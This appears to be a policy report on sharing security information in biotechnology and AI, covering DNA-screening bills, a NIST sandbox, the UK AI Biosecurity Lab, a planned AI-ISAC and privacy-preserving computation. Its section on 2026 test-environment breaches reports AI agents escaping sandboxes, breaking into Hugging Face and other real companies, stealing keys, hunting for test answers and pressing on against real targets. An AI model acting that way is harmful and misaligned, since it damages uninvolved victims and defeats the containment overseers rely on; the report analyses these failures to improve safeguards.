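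Many of the companies affected want a law that covers everyone. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA suppliers. Their support is some evidence that companies could bear the burden, although established suppliers would also benefit if the law raised costs for cheaper rivals. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules, among the risks.

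NTI wants Congress to combine two bills, H.R. 10197 and S. 3741 (which would also create a biotechnology sandbox), and pass the result early in the next Congress. The combined law would cover every DNA supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines selling to American or foreign customers, regardless of who funds the research. It would also be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which a future administration could revise without Congress.

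## Government hosts: a biotechnology sandbox, a biosecurity lab and an AI threat-sharing centre

A DNA supplier might show a public body some of the orders it would never show a competitor. An American bill would require suppliers to be able to share orders in this way, and would also create a biotechnology sandbox at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The British government is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with help from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration has been planning an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI since July 2025.

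### A common check for split orders

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) in the U.S. Senate on 29 January 2026. The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, a post for the Federation of American Scientists, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcomed it as a first practical step towards clearer oversight of biological risks.

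The bill's screening rules, which have received most of the attention, include a partial remedy for split orders. Suppliers' screening systems would have to be able to send information about orders for potential sequences of concern to a common "mechanism", in a form that protects privacy. The Commerce Department could run the mechanism itself or choose an independent organisation to run it. If a customer bought a third of a toxin gene from each of three suppliers, the mechanism could detect that the pieces belonged together.

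That would work only if suppliers submitted all three pieces. The bill requires the ability to submit information, which is not quite the same as requiring suppliers to submit every relevant order. It also covers only "potential" sequences of concern, which might exclude the harmless-looking pieces of a well-designed split. The mechanism's usefulness would depend largely on how Commerce interpreted "potential".

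Still, the bill includes penalties, which a voluntary exchange between competitors usually lacks. Commerce would audit suppliers and test them at random with disguised orders. A court could order a company that broke the screening rules to pay up to $750,000.

### Who could use the sandbox

The bill devotes only about two pages to the sandbox. NIST's director would have a year to set it up, working with whichever agencies, companies, academics and civil society groups the director considered appropriate. The bill sets no entry criteria, so a large DNA supplier, a start-up with an untried screening tool and an AI developer could all plausibly take part, but none would have a right to a place.

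NIST would use the sandbox to securely test tools for biosecurity, biosafety and responsible biotechnology. Screening software is an obvious candidate. Microsoft's researchers had to recruit their own group of suppliers and software makers to test such software against redesigned toxins, and the next team could take its designs to NIST instead. However, NIST could hire private facilities for the tests, so a company's software might run in a competitor's laboratory.

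NIST would also work with outside experts to test methods of governance. For example, they might compare two ways of checking a customer's identity by counting how many simulated impostors got past each one. NIST would report on this work to the Secretary of Commerce once a year. The bill doesn't require a report on how the tools performed, so the public might never learn whether the testing had improved them.

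The White House science office would have to consider any promising methods while reorganising federal oversight of biology. But the reorganisation would begin within about six months of the bill becoming law, and the sandbox would not have to open until six months after that. The sandbox's findings could influence later changes but would probably come too late for the original plan.

The bill has no confidentiality rule for test results either, and NIST would also support the audits of suppliers. A supplier that brought a weak tool to the sandbox would therefore reveal the weakness to an agency that helps decide whether the supplier passes its audit. An honest supplier might reasonably wait until the tool worked, by which time the sandbox would be little help.

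### Testing tools or relaxing rules?

Regulators often use "sandbox" to mean a scheme in which a company tries a new product on real customers while the regulator relaxes some of the usual rules, as financial regulators have done with payment services. This differs from a closed test environment, but people discussing S. 3741 sometimes use language that could describe either.

Mondaq describes the bill's sandbox as a place to test tools and a way to allow "more flexible biosecurity policymaking". ARI (2026), an advocacy group, presents it as a way to keep security from stifling progress. But the bill gives NIST no power to waive a rule, so a supplier testing a quicker identity check in the sandbox would still have to use the required check on its real customers.

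Outside the sandbox, the bill would let suppliers offer faster reviews to universities and other institutions with good records, and let Commerce exempt clearly harmless sequences from customer checks.

Keeping the sandbox closed seems right for DNA. A company can usually refund its customers if a trial of a payment app goes wrong, but nobody can recall a dangerous sequence after a customer has copied it. The disadvantage is that invented customers will not behave exactly like real ones, so NIST could approve a method that later proves annoying or easy to evade.

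### What the House has done

PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists the House bill as introduced on 31 August and assigned to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill's official title refers to the security of nucleic acid synthesis and doesn't mention a sandbox. The bill could still contain one, since the official title of S. 3741 doesn't mention its sandbox either. NTI's proposal for combining the two bills begins with who must screen orders and who tests the screeners. If negotiators agreed on those points, they could drop the sandbox without losing much support.

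Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

In July 2026 the House passed a more modest bill, H.R. 3029, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes a NIST-organised consortium in which companies, academics, non-profits and users would help develop voluntary screening standards. Companies could compare methods there, but nobody would have to contribute data.

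The version of H.R. 3029 in the U.S. House's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025) would authorise $5 million a year from 2026 to 2030, whereas S. 3741 authorises no money for its sandbox. Congress would still have to provide the $5 million a year in a separate spending law.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced its AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures, according to the government's text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. Testing whether AI models can help people make biological weapons is not among these first tasks.

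Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models. It will receive another £120 million, according to Reid (2026), who reported for Bloomberg in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (the published version mistakenly gives the sums in euros).

The lab's backers are contributing quite different things.

| Backer | Contribution |
|---|---|
| British government | £100 million in funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models |
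| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research; it "will look to provide" access to its models |
| Basecamp Research, a British AI and biology company | Access to its biology models and technical expertise |

OpenAI and Anthropic account for up to two-thirds of the £300 million total, but most of their share is credit, which the lab can spend only on the products of the company that gave it. Credit may also cost the company less than its face value. For example, if OpenAI spent £30 (an invented figure) to provide a service with a list price of £100, its £100 million would cost it £30 million. The lab can't pay a virologist with credits, so it will need the government's money, and any philanthropic donations it attracts, for staff and equipment.

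### How independent can the lab be?

The government says the lab will be an independent non-profit with enough freedom to work quickly. A scientific advisory committee will include people from universities, industry and charities, but the government had not named the committee's members when it announced the lab.

Because the government provides the flexible money, the companies have less control than their share of the total suggests. But their credits could still gradually move the lab towards their products, even if nobody asked it to use them. For example, its scientists might build an outbreak detector on Claude and later find that a free model works nearly as well. They would have to run the free model with their limited cash, while credits would continue to pay for Claude.

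People also move between the government and the companies. Matt Clifford, who praised the lab on Anthropic's behalf in Reid's article, was previously the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Such moves are a good reason to publish the terms of the companies' support, though they aren't evidence of a bad decision. Outsiders would want to know how long each commitment lasts, whether a backer sees results before publication, and whether it can withdraw access after an unflattering result.

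Such conflicts are tolerable in a lab that looks for outbreaks. They would be much more serious if the lab also judged whether its backers' models were safe to release, so it makes sense to leave that work with the AI Security Institute.

The lab is a limited form of pooling. OpenAI and Anthropic are each giving it access to their models, which lets scientists try both companies' models on the same problem without either company seeing the other's systems. But the government has not described any exchange of threat information between the companies. If the lab's scientists found that an OpenAI model gave dangerous advice, it is unclear whether they would warn Anthropic to check for the same fault.

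The lab will develop tools for the centres in the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*, a £1 billion public investment. Google DeepMind has its own programme, which began with more than 15 partnerships, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*.

### The AI threat-sharing centre that has not arrived

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector such as banking or water.

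AI companies would probably use the centre to exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert other industries. If a developer caught someone using its model to write malware that targets water pumps, the government could warn water companies. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement does not provide for such warnings to water companies.

In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the American cyber defence agency, told reporters that agencies were still circulating a draft memo and that he knew of no launch date. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he said the government did not want to duplicate private groups and was still working out how much control to give industry. These are fair concerns. A developer with a small security team may not want to write up the same jailbreak for two organisations. But the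 delay leaves every company outside the Forum without a regular channel for sharing threat information.

Deciding who should run such a centre has since become harder. In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA had no visible role, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion, and experts warned that the task force could struggle without it (Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

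CNA reported that on 12 November the task force's vice chair talked about progress on national standards for reporting AI safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. This suggests the administration was still settling basic rules 16 months after the Action Plan.

Part of the problem may be that AI is not among the 16 critical infrastructure sectors the government recognises. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that urged the government to add AI and make CISA the lead agency. Designation would at least make it clearer who was responsible.

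The government has moved faster on a narrower task, a clearinghouse for software weaknesses called Gold Eagle, which the White House announced in July. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that it collects reports of flaws found by AI, checks them, removes duplicates and helps get fixes to the people who need them. It is not a substitute for an AI-ISAC, because reports of active attacks still go elsewhere and a list of banned users would not fit in Gold Eagle either.

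### What companies can use in the meantime

In January 2025, CISA released an AI playbook that explains how companies can tell the government about attacks on their AI systems. It is for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA plans with companies and foreign partners. CISA asked members to build the playbook's voluntary procedures into their own emergency plans. The playbook also describes the legal protections for shared information, but it can't add to them, so it does little for a company whose problem the law doesn't cover.

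CISA also created a set of councils called ANCHOR-CI in mid-2026 to replace an advisory framework from 2006, according to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026). One type of council is for industries that span several sectors or fit none of them. AI and biotechnology both seem to qualify, and a council could put their security staff in regular contact with utilities and hospitals.

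However, ANCHOR-CI appears to lack liability protection. Edwards describes councils that exchange information and advise the department, but mentions no protection from lawsuits over what members disclose. A developer that described a break-in at a meeting would have to rely mainly on the 2015 cyber-sharing law, and its lawyers might well advise it not to disclose the incident.

### Biotechnology's own centre

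Biotechnology companies already have an ISAC, the Bio-ISAC, which concentrates on attacks against the companies themselves. Starks (2026), in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*, reported on two bills to strengthen the industry's defences. Amgen and Boston Scientific had both disclosed cyberattacks in the two months before that report. Biotechnology is spread across the health, agricultural and industrial sectors, so no single part of the government's system is designed specifically for it.

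One of the bills would give Homeland Security 45 days to draw up and carry out a work plan, according to the National Law Review. The department would identify biotechnology's information-sharing organisations and plan how to get the industry represented on the relevant councils. This could give the Bio-ISAC a firmer connection to the government without creating a new sector.

It could warn drug companies about criminals sending them fake invoices without necessarily helping to protect the public from dangerous customers, such as someone ordering parts of a toxin gene. The planned AI-ISAC has a similar limitation, because its stated concern is the security of AI and critical infrastructure. Unless someone widens their purposes, both centres could work well and still never connect a banned AI account with a suspicious DNA order.

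### The price of a public host

A public host removes one of the main commercial fears about sharing. NIST doesn't sell genes, so a supplier need not worry that NIST will use the supplier's order records to win customers. Congress can also require companies to contribute, which would reduce free riding more reliably than peer pressure.

But an American agency may have to release information it receives, because anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act. S. 3741 would protect customer information that suppliers send to the split-order mechanism, but it has no similar protection for sandbox results. Suppose NIST found that a supplier's software missed 30 of 100 disguised toxins, a result that would be of great interest to an attacker. The supplier could argue that the result was confidential business information, which the Freedom of Information Act already exempts,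 but it might not win.

Britain's lab may avoid some of this because it is a non-profit outside government departments, although it is unclear how far freedom of information law will apply to it. Less disclosure would reassure the companies but make it harder for the public to check their influence.

Companies also face changes in political control. By October 2026, a developer that had built its procedures around CISA's playbook in early 2025 would have found a White House task force coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies. The new officials may be capable, but they are not the people the developer agreed to trust. A later government could also want to use the information for another purpose.

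Funding is just as uncertain. ANCHOR-CI has an initial term of two years, which the Homeland Security secretary can extend. The FBI's Countershift campaign against AI-driven attacks began on 30 November and runs for only 90 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*. NIST's work under the November screening policy, NSTM-6, also depends on available money. A supplier might spend months connecting its ordering system to a government service that then closes.

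Congress could reduce these risks by funding the split-order mechanism for several years and having Commerce choose an independent organisation to run it, as S. 3741 permits. The winners of the next election would then have less direct control over the data. The bill would also need a rule for closing the mechanism down, because it does not currently specify who would keep or destroy the suppliers' records if funding ran out.

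## The 2026 test-environment breaches and what they show about shared sandboxes

A sandbox has to contain the models being tested, whoever hosts it. In 2026, models under test broke into the systems of real companies uninvolved in the tests. OpenAI ran some of these tests itself. The contractor Irregular ran others for four competing developers, and a mistake in its test environment affected all four.

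### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, taking many steps without human direction, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for answers to the test.

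Between 10 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys for its working systems, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also misused accounts or software belonging to customers of two other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents overloaded an internal service and it failed. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, before the managers responsible understood what the agents' messages meant. METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them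 to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so the account of the missed signs comes mainly from OpenAI.

### One contractor, four developers

Irregular is a Tel Aviv start-up that tests AI models before release. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that the company has roughly 45 employees and about $80 million in funding. In a typical test, Irregular tells a model that it is in a safe environment and instructs it to carry out a cyberattack.

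Anthropic and OpenAI have named Irregular in their accounts of breaches. Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement in August, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google did so in September, and that Irregular then confirmed that all four companies' breaches came from the same issue. Irregular was not involved in the Hugging Face tests.

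| Developer | What its models did in Irregular's tests | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations, took passwords and keys, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Broke into one website | 4 August |
| Meta | Broke into one outside company | Early August |
| Google | Broke into three companies, without causing harm according to Google | 18 September |

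The table adds up to eight victims, but the true number is probably lower because some developers' models attacked the same website. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model also published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.

### What each party says went wrong

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were connected. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have checked the connection and watched the tests more closely. OpenAI (2026) also describes a misconfigured environment that should have been offline. In November, Irregular's chief executive said that the isolation controls had not been configured and that the company corrected this the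 same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

A second mistake made the first one worse. Irregular had invented a company for the models to attack, but the fictional company's name matched a real website's address. Several models found the website and mistook it for their target.

The models behaved differently once they had evidence that a target was real. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 continued, while a newer research model stopped. Google said Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Meta said its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

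Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three cases involved a different scenario and only one involved the matching company name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, arguing that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. The common factor seems to be the open internet connection, and a better choice of company name would have prevented only some of the harm.

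The breaches were also easy to miss. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into a real system. Someone who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing even one of them.

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents defeated controls by exploiting flaws that nobody knew about, whereas Irregular's machines had an open connection that a routine check could have found. A host that fixed only Irregular's mistake would still be vulnerable to attacks on unknown flaws.

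### How one mistake reaches everyone

In a common-mode failure, one fault affects several systems that would otherwise fail separately. The four developers were all exposed to the same mistake because each used Irregular, even though they had not agreed to pool their tests.

In an invented example, four developers each build their own sandbox. Each sandbox has a 10% chance per year of a mistake that lets a model out, and the mistakes are independent. The developers could instead share one sandbox with the same 10% chance, and a mistake would then affect all four developers.

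| Developers affected in a year | Four separate sandboxes | One shared sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.61% | 90% |
| One | 29.16% | 0% |
| Two | 4.86% | 0% |
| Three | 0.36% | 0% |
| All four | 0.01% | 10% |
| **Expected number** | **0.4** | **0.4** |

The expected number of developers affected each year is 0.4 in both cases, because four separate 10% chances of affecting one developer add up to the same as one 10% chance of affecting four. The shared sandbox has more years without any trouble, but all four developers fail together once in ten years on average, compared with once in 10,000 years with separate sandboxes.

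Shared and separate sandboxes would be equally bad over the long run if each failure did the same damage. A shared sandbox is worse if simultaneous failures do extra damage, such as when four developers lose their main safety test in the same week. One victim may also suffer several attacks. Irregular reported that different models had attacked the website with the matching name.

There are also good arguments for sharing a sandbox. Four developers could afford a better security team together than separately. If that team halved the annual chance of a mistake to 5%, the expected number of affected developers would fall to 0.2 a year, although a mistake would still affect all four once in 20 years on average. Separate sandboxes may also not fail independently, since their builders may use the same software.

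A shared mistake can also be easier to find. Once Anthropic discovered the open connection, Irregular could warn its other customers. If there had been four unrelated mistakes, each developer would have had to find its own.

Developers could keep some of the savings by sharing test scenarios but running them in separately built environments. An open connection in one environment would then affect only that environment's owner. A badly chosen company name in a shared scenario would still affect every developer who used it, so somebody would have to check the scenarios too.

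### What else a shared sandbox exposes

**Model weights** are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A sandbox that held several companies' weights would be a very valuable target. The main safeguard is least access, which means giving each person and program only what the task requires. Developers can keep the weights on their own machines and let testers query the model remotely, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. If a model has to run on the host's machines, a secure enclave might help. In October, American agencies recommended least access and particular attention to any route by which an agent could copy weights, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026).

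Test results and records can reveal a company's unreleased capabilities to rivals, even if nobody accesses the model weights. Separate tenancy reduces this risk by giving each company its own machines, accounts and records within the shared service, but it can't prevent every disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the public about internal research models because those models had been involved in breaches.

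Separate tenancy also has to cover whatever a model leaves behind. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) conducted 122 runs of a cyber test across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in ten of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI found no resulting harm, although one agent had tried to trick a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reused an access key that another developer's agent had left publicly visible online. Separate machines would not have been enough, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. The host also needs to restrict that access and remove whatever each run leaves behind before the next one starts.

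**Test questions** can leak into training data. During the Hugging Face breach, agents using GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset, where other developers could have collected it. A host can reduce this risk by withholding questions and answers from models and their developers, and by replacing any that leak. In July, NIST began a testing programme that withholds data in this way, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

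**A store of known weaknesses** is a target for intruders. At Hugging Face, the intruders were the models under test, which were looking for answers. The host should keep such a store outside the sandbox, let each user see only the entries it needs, and delete working attacks once everyone has fixed the weakness. Access restrictions can still fail. Tom's Hardware reported that outsiders reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos even though the company had limited it to selected users.

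Two more safeguards address the mistake that affected Irregular's customers. Before every run, the host can test isolation by trying to reach the internet from each machine, and cancel the run if any attempt succeeds. This check takes little effort, but it would not stop agents like OpenAI's that find an unknown flaw during the test. To stop those, the host also needs to monitor the run live and be able to shut it down.

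The other safeguard is a contractual duty to notify everyone who used a faulty environment. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a customer should be able to learn, months later, whether its tests used a configuration that turned out to be wrong. The contractor would have to record the configuration used for each test. This seems a modest request, since a customer without this record may have to search through thousands of runs, as Anthropic did.

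### Who learned of the breaches, and from whom

| Date in 2026 | Who learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown AI agent |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | They compared evidence and linked their investigations |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic | It reviewed its tests after OpenAI's public statement of 21 July |
| 27 July | Irregular and the affected organisations Anthropic could reach | Anthropic told them |
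| 29 July | OpenAI | Irregular told it about the breach in Irregular's tests |
| Late July | Google | Irregular told it |
| 3 August | OpenAI | AISI told it about GPT-5.6 Sol's actions |

The Hugging Face investigation shows what companies can learn by pooling threat information. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had collected. It contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI system in its records. Within a day, the two companies knew they were probably investigating the same incident.

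OpenAI's public statement also helped uncover the problem at Irregular. Anthropic began its review two days after the statement and had found all three cases by the next day. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed the break-in.

It is unclear whether the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement helped. All four developers belong to the Forum, but Anthropic says OpenAI's public report prompted its review, and OpenAI names Irregular and AISI as the sources of its later warnings. The developers may also have shared confidential warnings that they did not mention publicly. The agreement's categories would cover a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own, but they less clearly cover a contractor's open internet connection, which is not a flaw in any model.

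If OpenAI had told other developers in late May that its agents were getting onto the internet, Anthropic might have reviewed its tests up to eight weeks sooner. This would not have prevented the April break-in, but the victims could have secured their systems earlier. However, OpenAI's own managers did not yet understand what the internal team had seen, so an agreement between companies to share warnings would not have been enough.

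A warning is also useful only if the recipient acts on it. AISI started its test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's statement, with internet access and no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time. It later admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

Irregular told the affected developers within days, but the public learned of the breaches much later. On 7 August, Irregular would not say whether any other clients were affected. In its post later that month, it said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", yet Google had said nothing publicly. Google confirmed its breaches only after journalists asked about them. The company compared the incidents to a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws, according to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real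 companies in May test*. The comparison is weak because the three breached companies had not invited this testing.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and stopped training it. It also promised more isolated sandboxes, less internet access and closer monitoring. It began reviewing how outside testers agree on a test's limits and report problems. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the first day of its review. It plans to monitor tests continuously and check its contractors more rigorously.

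Irregular disabled the faulty test and said it would document each setup with its customers, have people review more of the models' actions, and recheck invented names before each run. Google's security chief said the company had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests.

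These changes address the known mistakes, but outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word for them. Woodward complained that Irregular gave no dates for its improvements, named nobody responsible for them, and offered no way to verify them. An evaluator working inside the company could check such promises more easily than someone who can only read its blog.

Three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published their own advice on 16 October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document uses "super intelligence" because a presidential order required agencies to adopt the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The agencies recommend that organisations verify containment before restarting an agent, coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and inform the public. All ten practices are voluntary, so a contractor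 that discovers a fault could still decline to warn its other customers unless a contract or law required it to.

The advice is mainly for organisations that train or test models, not for those whose systems the models might enter. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that potential victims should keep their own records of what agents do in their systems. His company has a commercial interest in this, but his advice is sensible. He reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach there, and a victim with good records might find out sooner.

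## Comparing data without revealing it: MELLODDY, SecureDNA and secure enclaves

Anyone who breaks into a shared database of weaknesses or customer records can copy everything in it. Companies can avoid creating one by each keeping their own data and using cryptography, or specially protected computer chips, to compute a joint result. Drug companies have trained a shared model this way, DNA suppliers can check orders against a list they never see, and Google has let outsiders run a secret test on one of its models.

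The results of these methods always reveal something about the underlying data. The methods also can't ensure that a company is honest about the data it submits.

### Ten drug companies and one model

A drug company tests huge numbers of chemical compounds to find out, for instance, which ones block a particular protein. It can then train a model on the results to predict those for untested compounds. More test results usually improve the predictions, but companies guard them as trade secrets because patents do not yet protect most of them, as Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) explain in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*. According to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, a company would learn too much even from knowing which of its compounds resemble a rival's.

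MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022, let ten drug companies train a model together without exchanging compounds. They used federated learning, in which each company keeps its data and receives a copy of the model. In each round, a company runs the current model on its own test results and calculates how the model's numbers should change to fit those results better. It sends only those changes to a central server, which adds up the changes from all ten companies, updates the model and sends it back for the next round.

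The companies shared only part of the model. A shared "trunk" turned a compound's structure into a general description, and each company's private "head" used that description to predict the results of its own tests. A company therefore didn't have to tell its rivals what it was testing for.

Someone who sees one company's changes can still tell, with more than 90% accuracy, whether that company has tested a particular compound, according to Oldenhof and colleagues. This could reveal the company's business strategy to a rival. MELLODDY therefore had to stop even the central server from seeing what any one company sent.

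### A sum with hidden inputs

Secure aggregation lets a server add up numbers from several companies without seeing any individual company's number. Suppose three AI developers want to know how many accounts they banned in total last month for asking about a certain toxin, but none wants to reveal its own figure. Developer A banned 12, B banned 5 and C banned 20.

Each pair of developers agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 999, called a mask. One adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it from its own. In this example, A and B choose 412, A and C choose 805, and B and C choose 267. Results above 999 or below 0 wrap around, so 1,229 becomes 229 and −140 becomes 860.

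| Developer | Calculation | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 + 412 + 805 = 1,229 | 229 |
| B | 5 − 412 + 267 = −140 | 860 |
| C | 20 − 805 − 267 = −1,052 | 948 |

The three numbers add up to 2,037, which wraps around to 37, the correct total. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The server can't learn anything about A from 229 alone, because random masks make every number from 0 to 999 equally likely. *LightSecAgg* (2021) works through the same three-way arrangement with whole models instead of counts, which is closer to what MELLODDY did.

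The total can still leak information. With only two firms, each could subtract its own count to find the other's, so *Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) defines the method for three or more. Two of the three developers could still combine their counts to work out the third's. Repeating the sum can also reveal a firm's count. If C left the group the next day and the total fell to 17, everyone would know that C's count had been 20.

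MELLODDY had this weakness. A company could still learn that somebody had tested a certain compound, but it couldn't tell who, as long as all ten companies took part in every round. A company that joined late or left early might have exposed itself. The engineers considered adding random noise to the changes, which would have put a mathematical limit on such leaks, but found it made the predictions unacceptably worse.

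Masks also hide mistakes and lies. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that a participant can submit any false numbers it likes, because the server cannot inspect them. If B claimed 500 bans, the total would look odd, but the server could not tell which developer was responsible. Oldenhof and colleagues did not worry much about this, because a drug company that submitted bad data would probably spoil its own model more than anyone else's. A developer reporting its own failures could have more to gain from a false figure.

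The method becomes harder to run as the group grows. Three firms need three masks and ten firms need 45, but a hundred would need 4,950. If a firm drops out partway through, its masks no longer cancel, and the remaining firms have to help the server remove them. *DisAgg* (2026) describes this step as the method's major drawback for large groups. The work should be manageable for six AI developers.

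### What MELLODDY gained, and who checked

The project used more than 2.6 billion test results, covering over 21 million compounds and more than 40,000 kinds of test, according to its results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022). All ten companies got better predictions than they had from their own data alone.

The gains were small, though. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports gains of 4% for models that sort compounds into categories and 2% for models that predict a quantity. These percentages appear to measure how much the shared model narrowed the gap between a company's own model and a perfect score. If a company's own model scored 0.70 out of 1, a 4% gain would raise the score to about 0.71. The range of compounds for which the models could make useful predictions also grew by a median of 12%.

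The improvement was markedly larger for tests of a drug's safety and of how the body processes it. Adding more data kept helping, but by less each time. These gains are modest for three years of work by ten large companies, but even slightly better predictions could be worth a lot in an industry where about 90% of drugs that reach clinical trials fail.

The published checks are hard for an outsider to assess. The results paper's abstract describes the platform as "audited for privacy and security" but does not name the auditor. Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022) reports that the companies also helped to evaluate the shared model. An outsider can't repeat that evaluation without the companies' secret data. All ten companies had a reason to present an expensive project as a success, although as competitors they had no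 obvious reason to flatter one another.

### Newer projects among drug companies

MELLODDY's organisers planned to offer the technology to the rest of the industry for a fee, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Other organisations now run similar schemes.

The Berlin company Apheris brought together AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda to improve OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how drugs attach to them. The five companies trained it on 20,167 private structures without moving the data out of their own systems. On another 1,056 structures held back for testing, the share of drug molecules that the model placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, according to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*.

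That result and MELLODDY's measure different things, so the first may not be as much better as it looks. MELLODDY compared the shared model with what each company could do alone. Apheris, which has a commercial interest in the result, seems to compare the finished model with the one the companies started from. A company might have achieved part of that gain by training OpenFold3 on its own structures alone.

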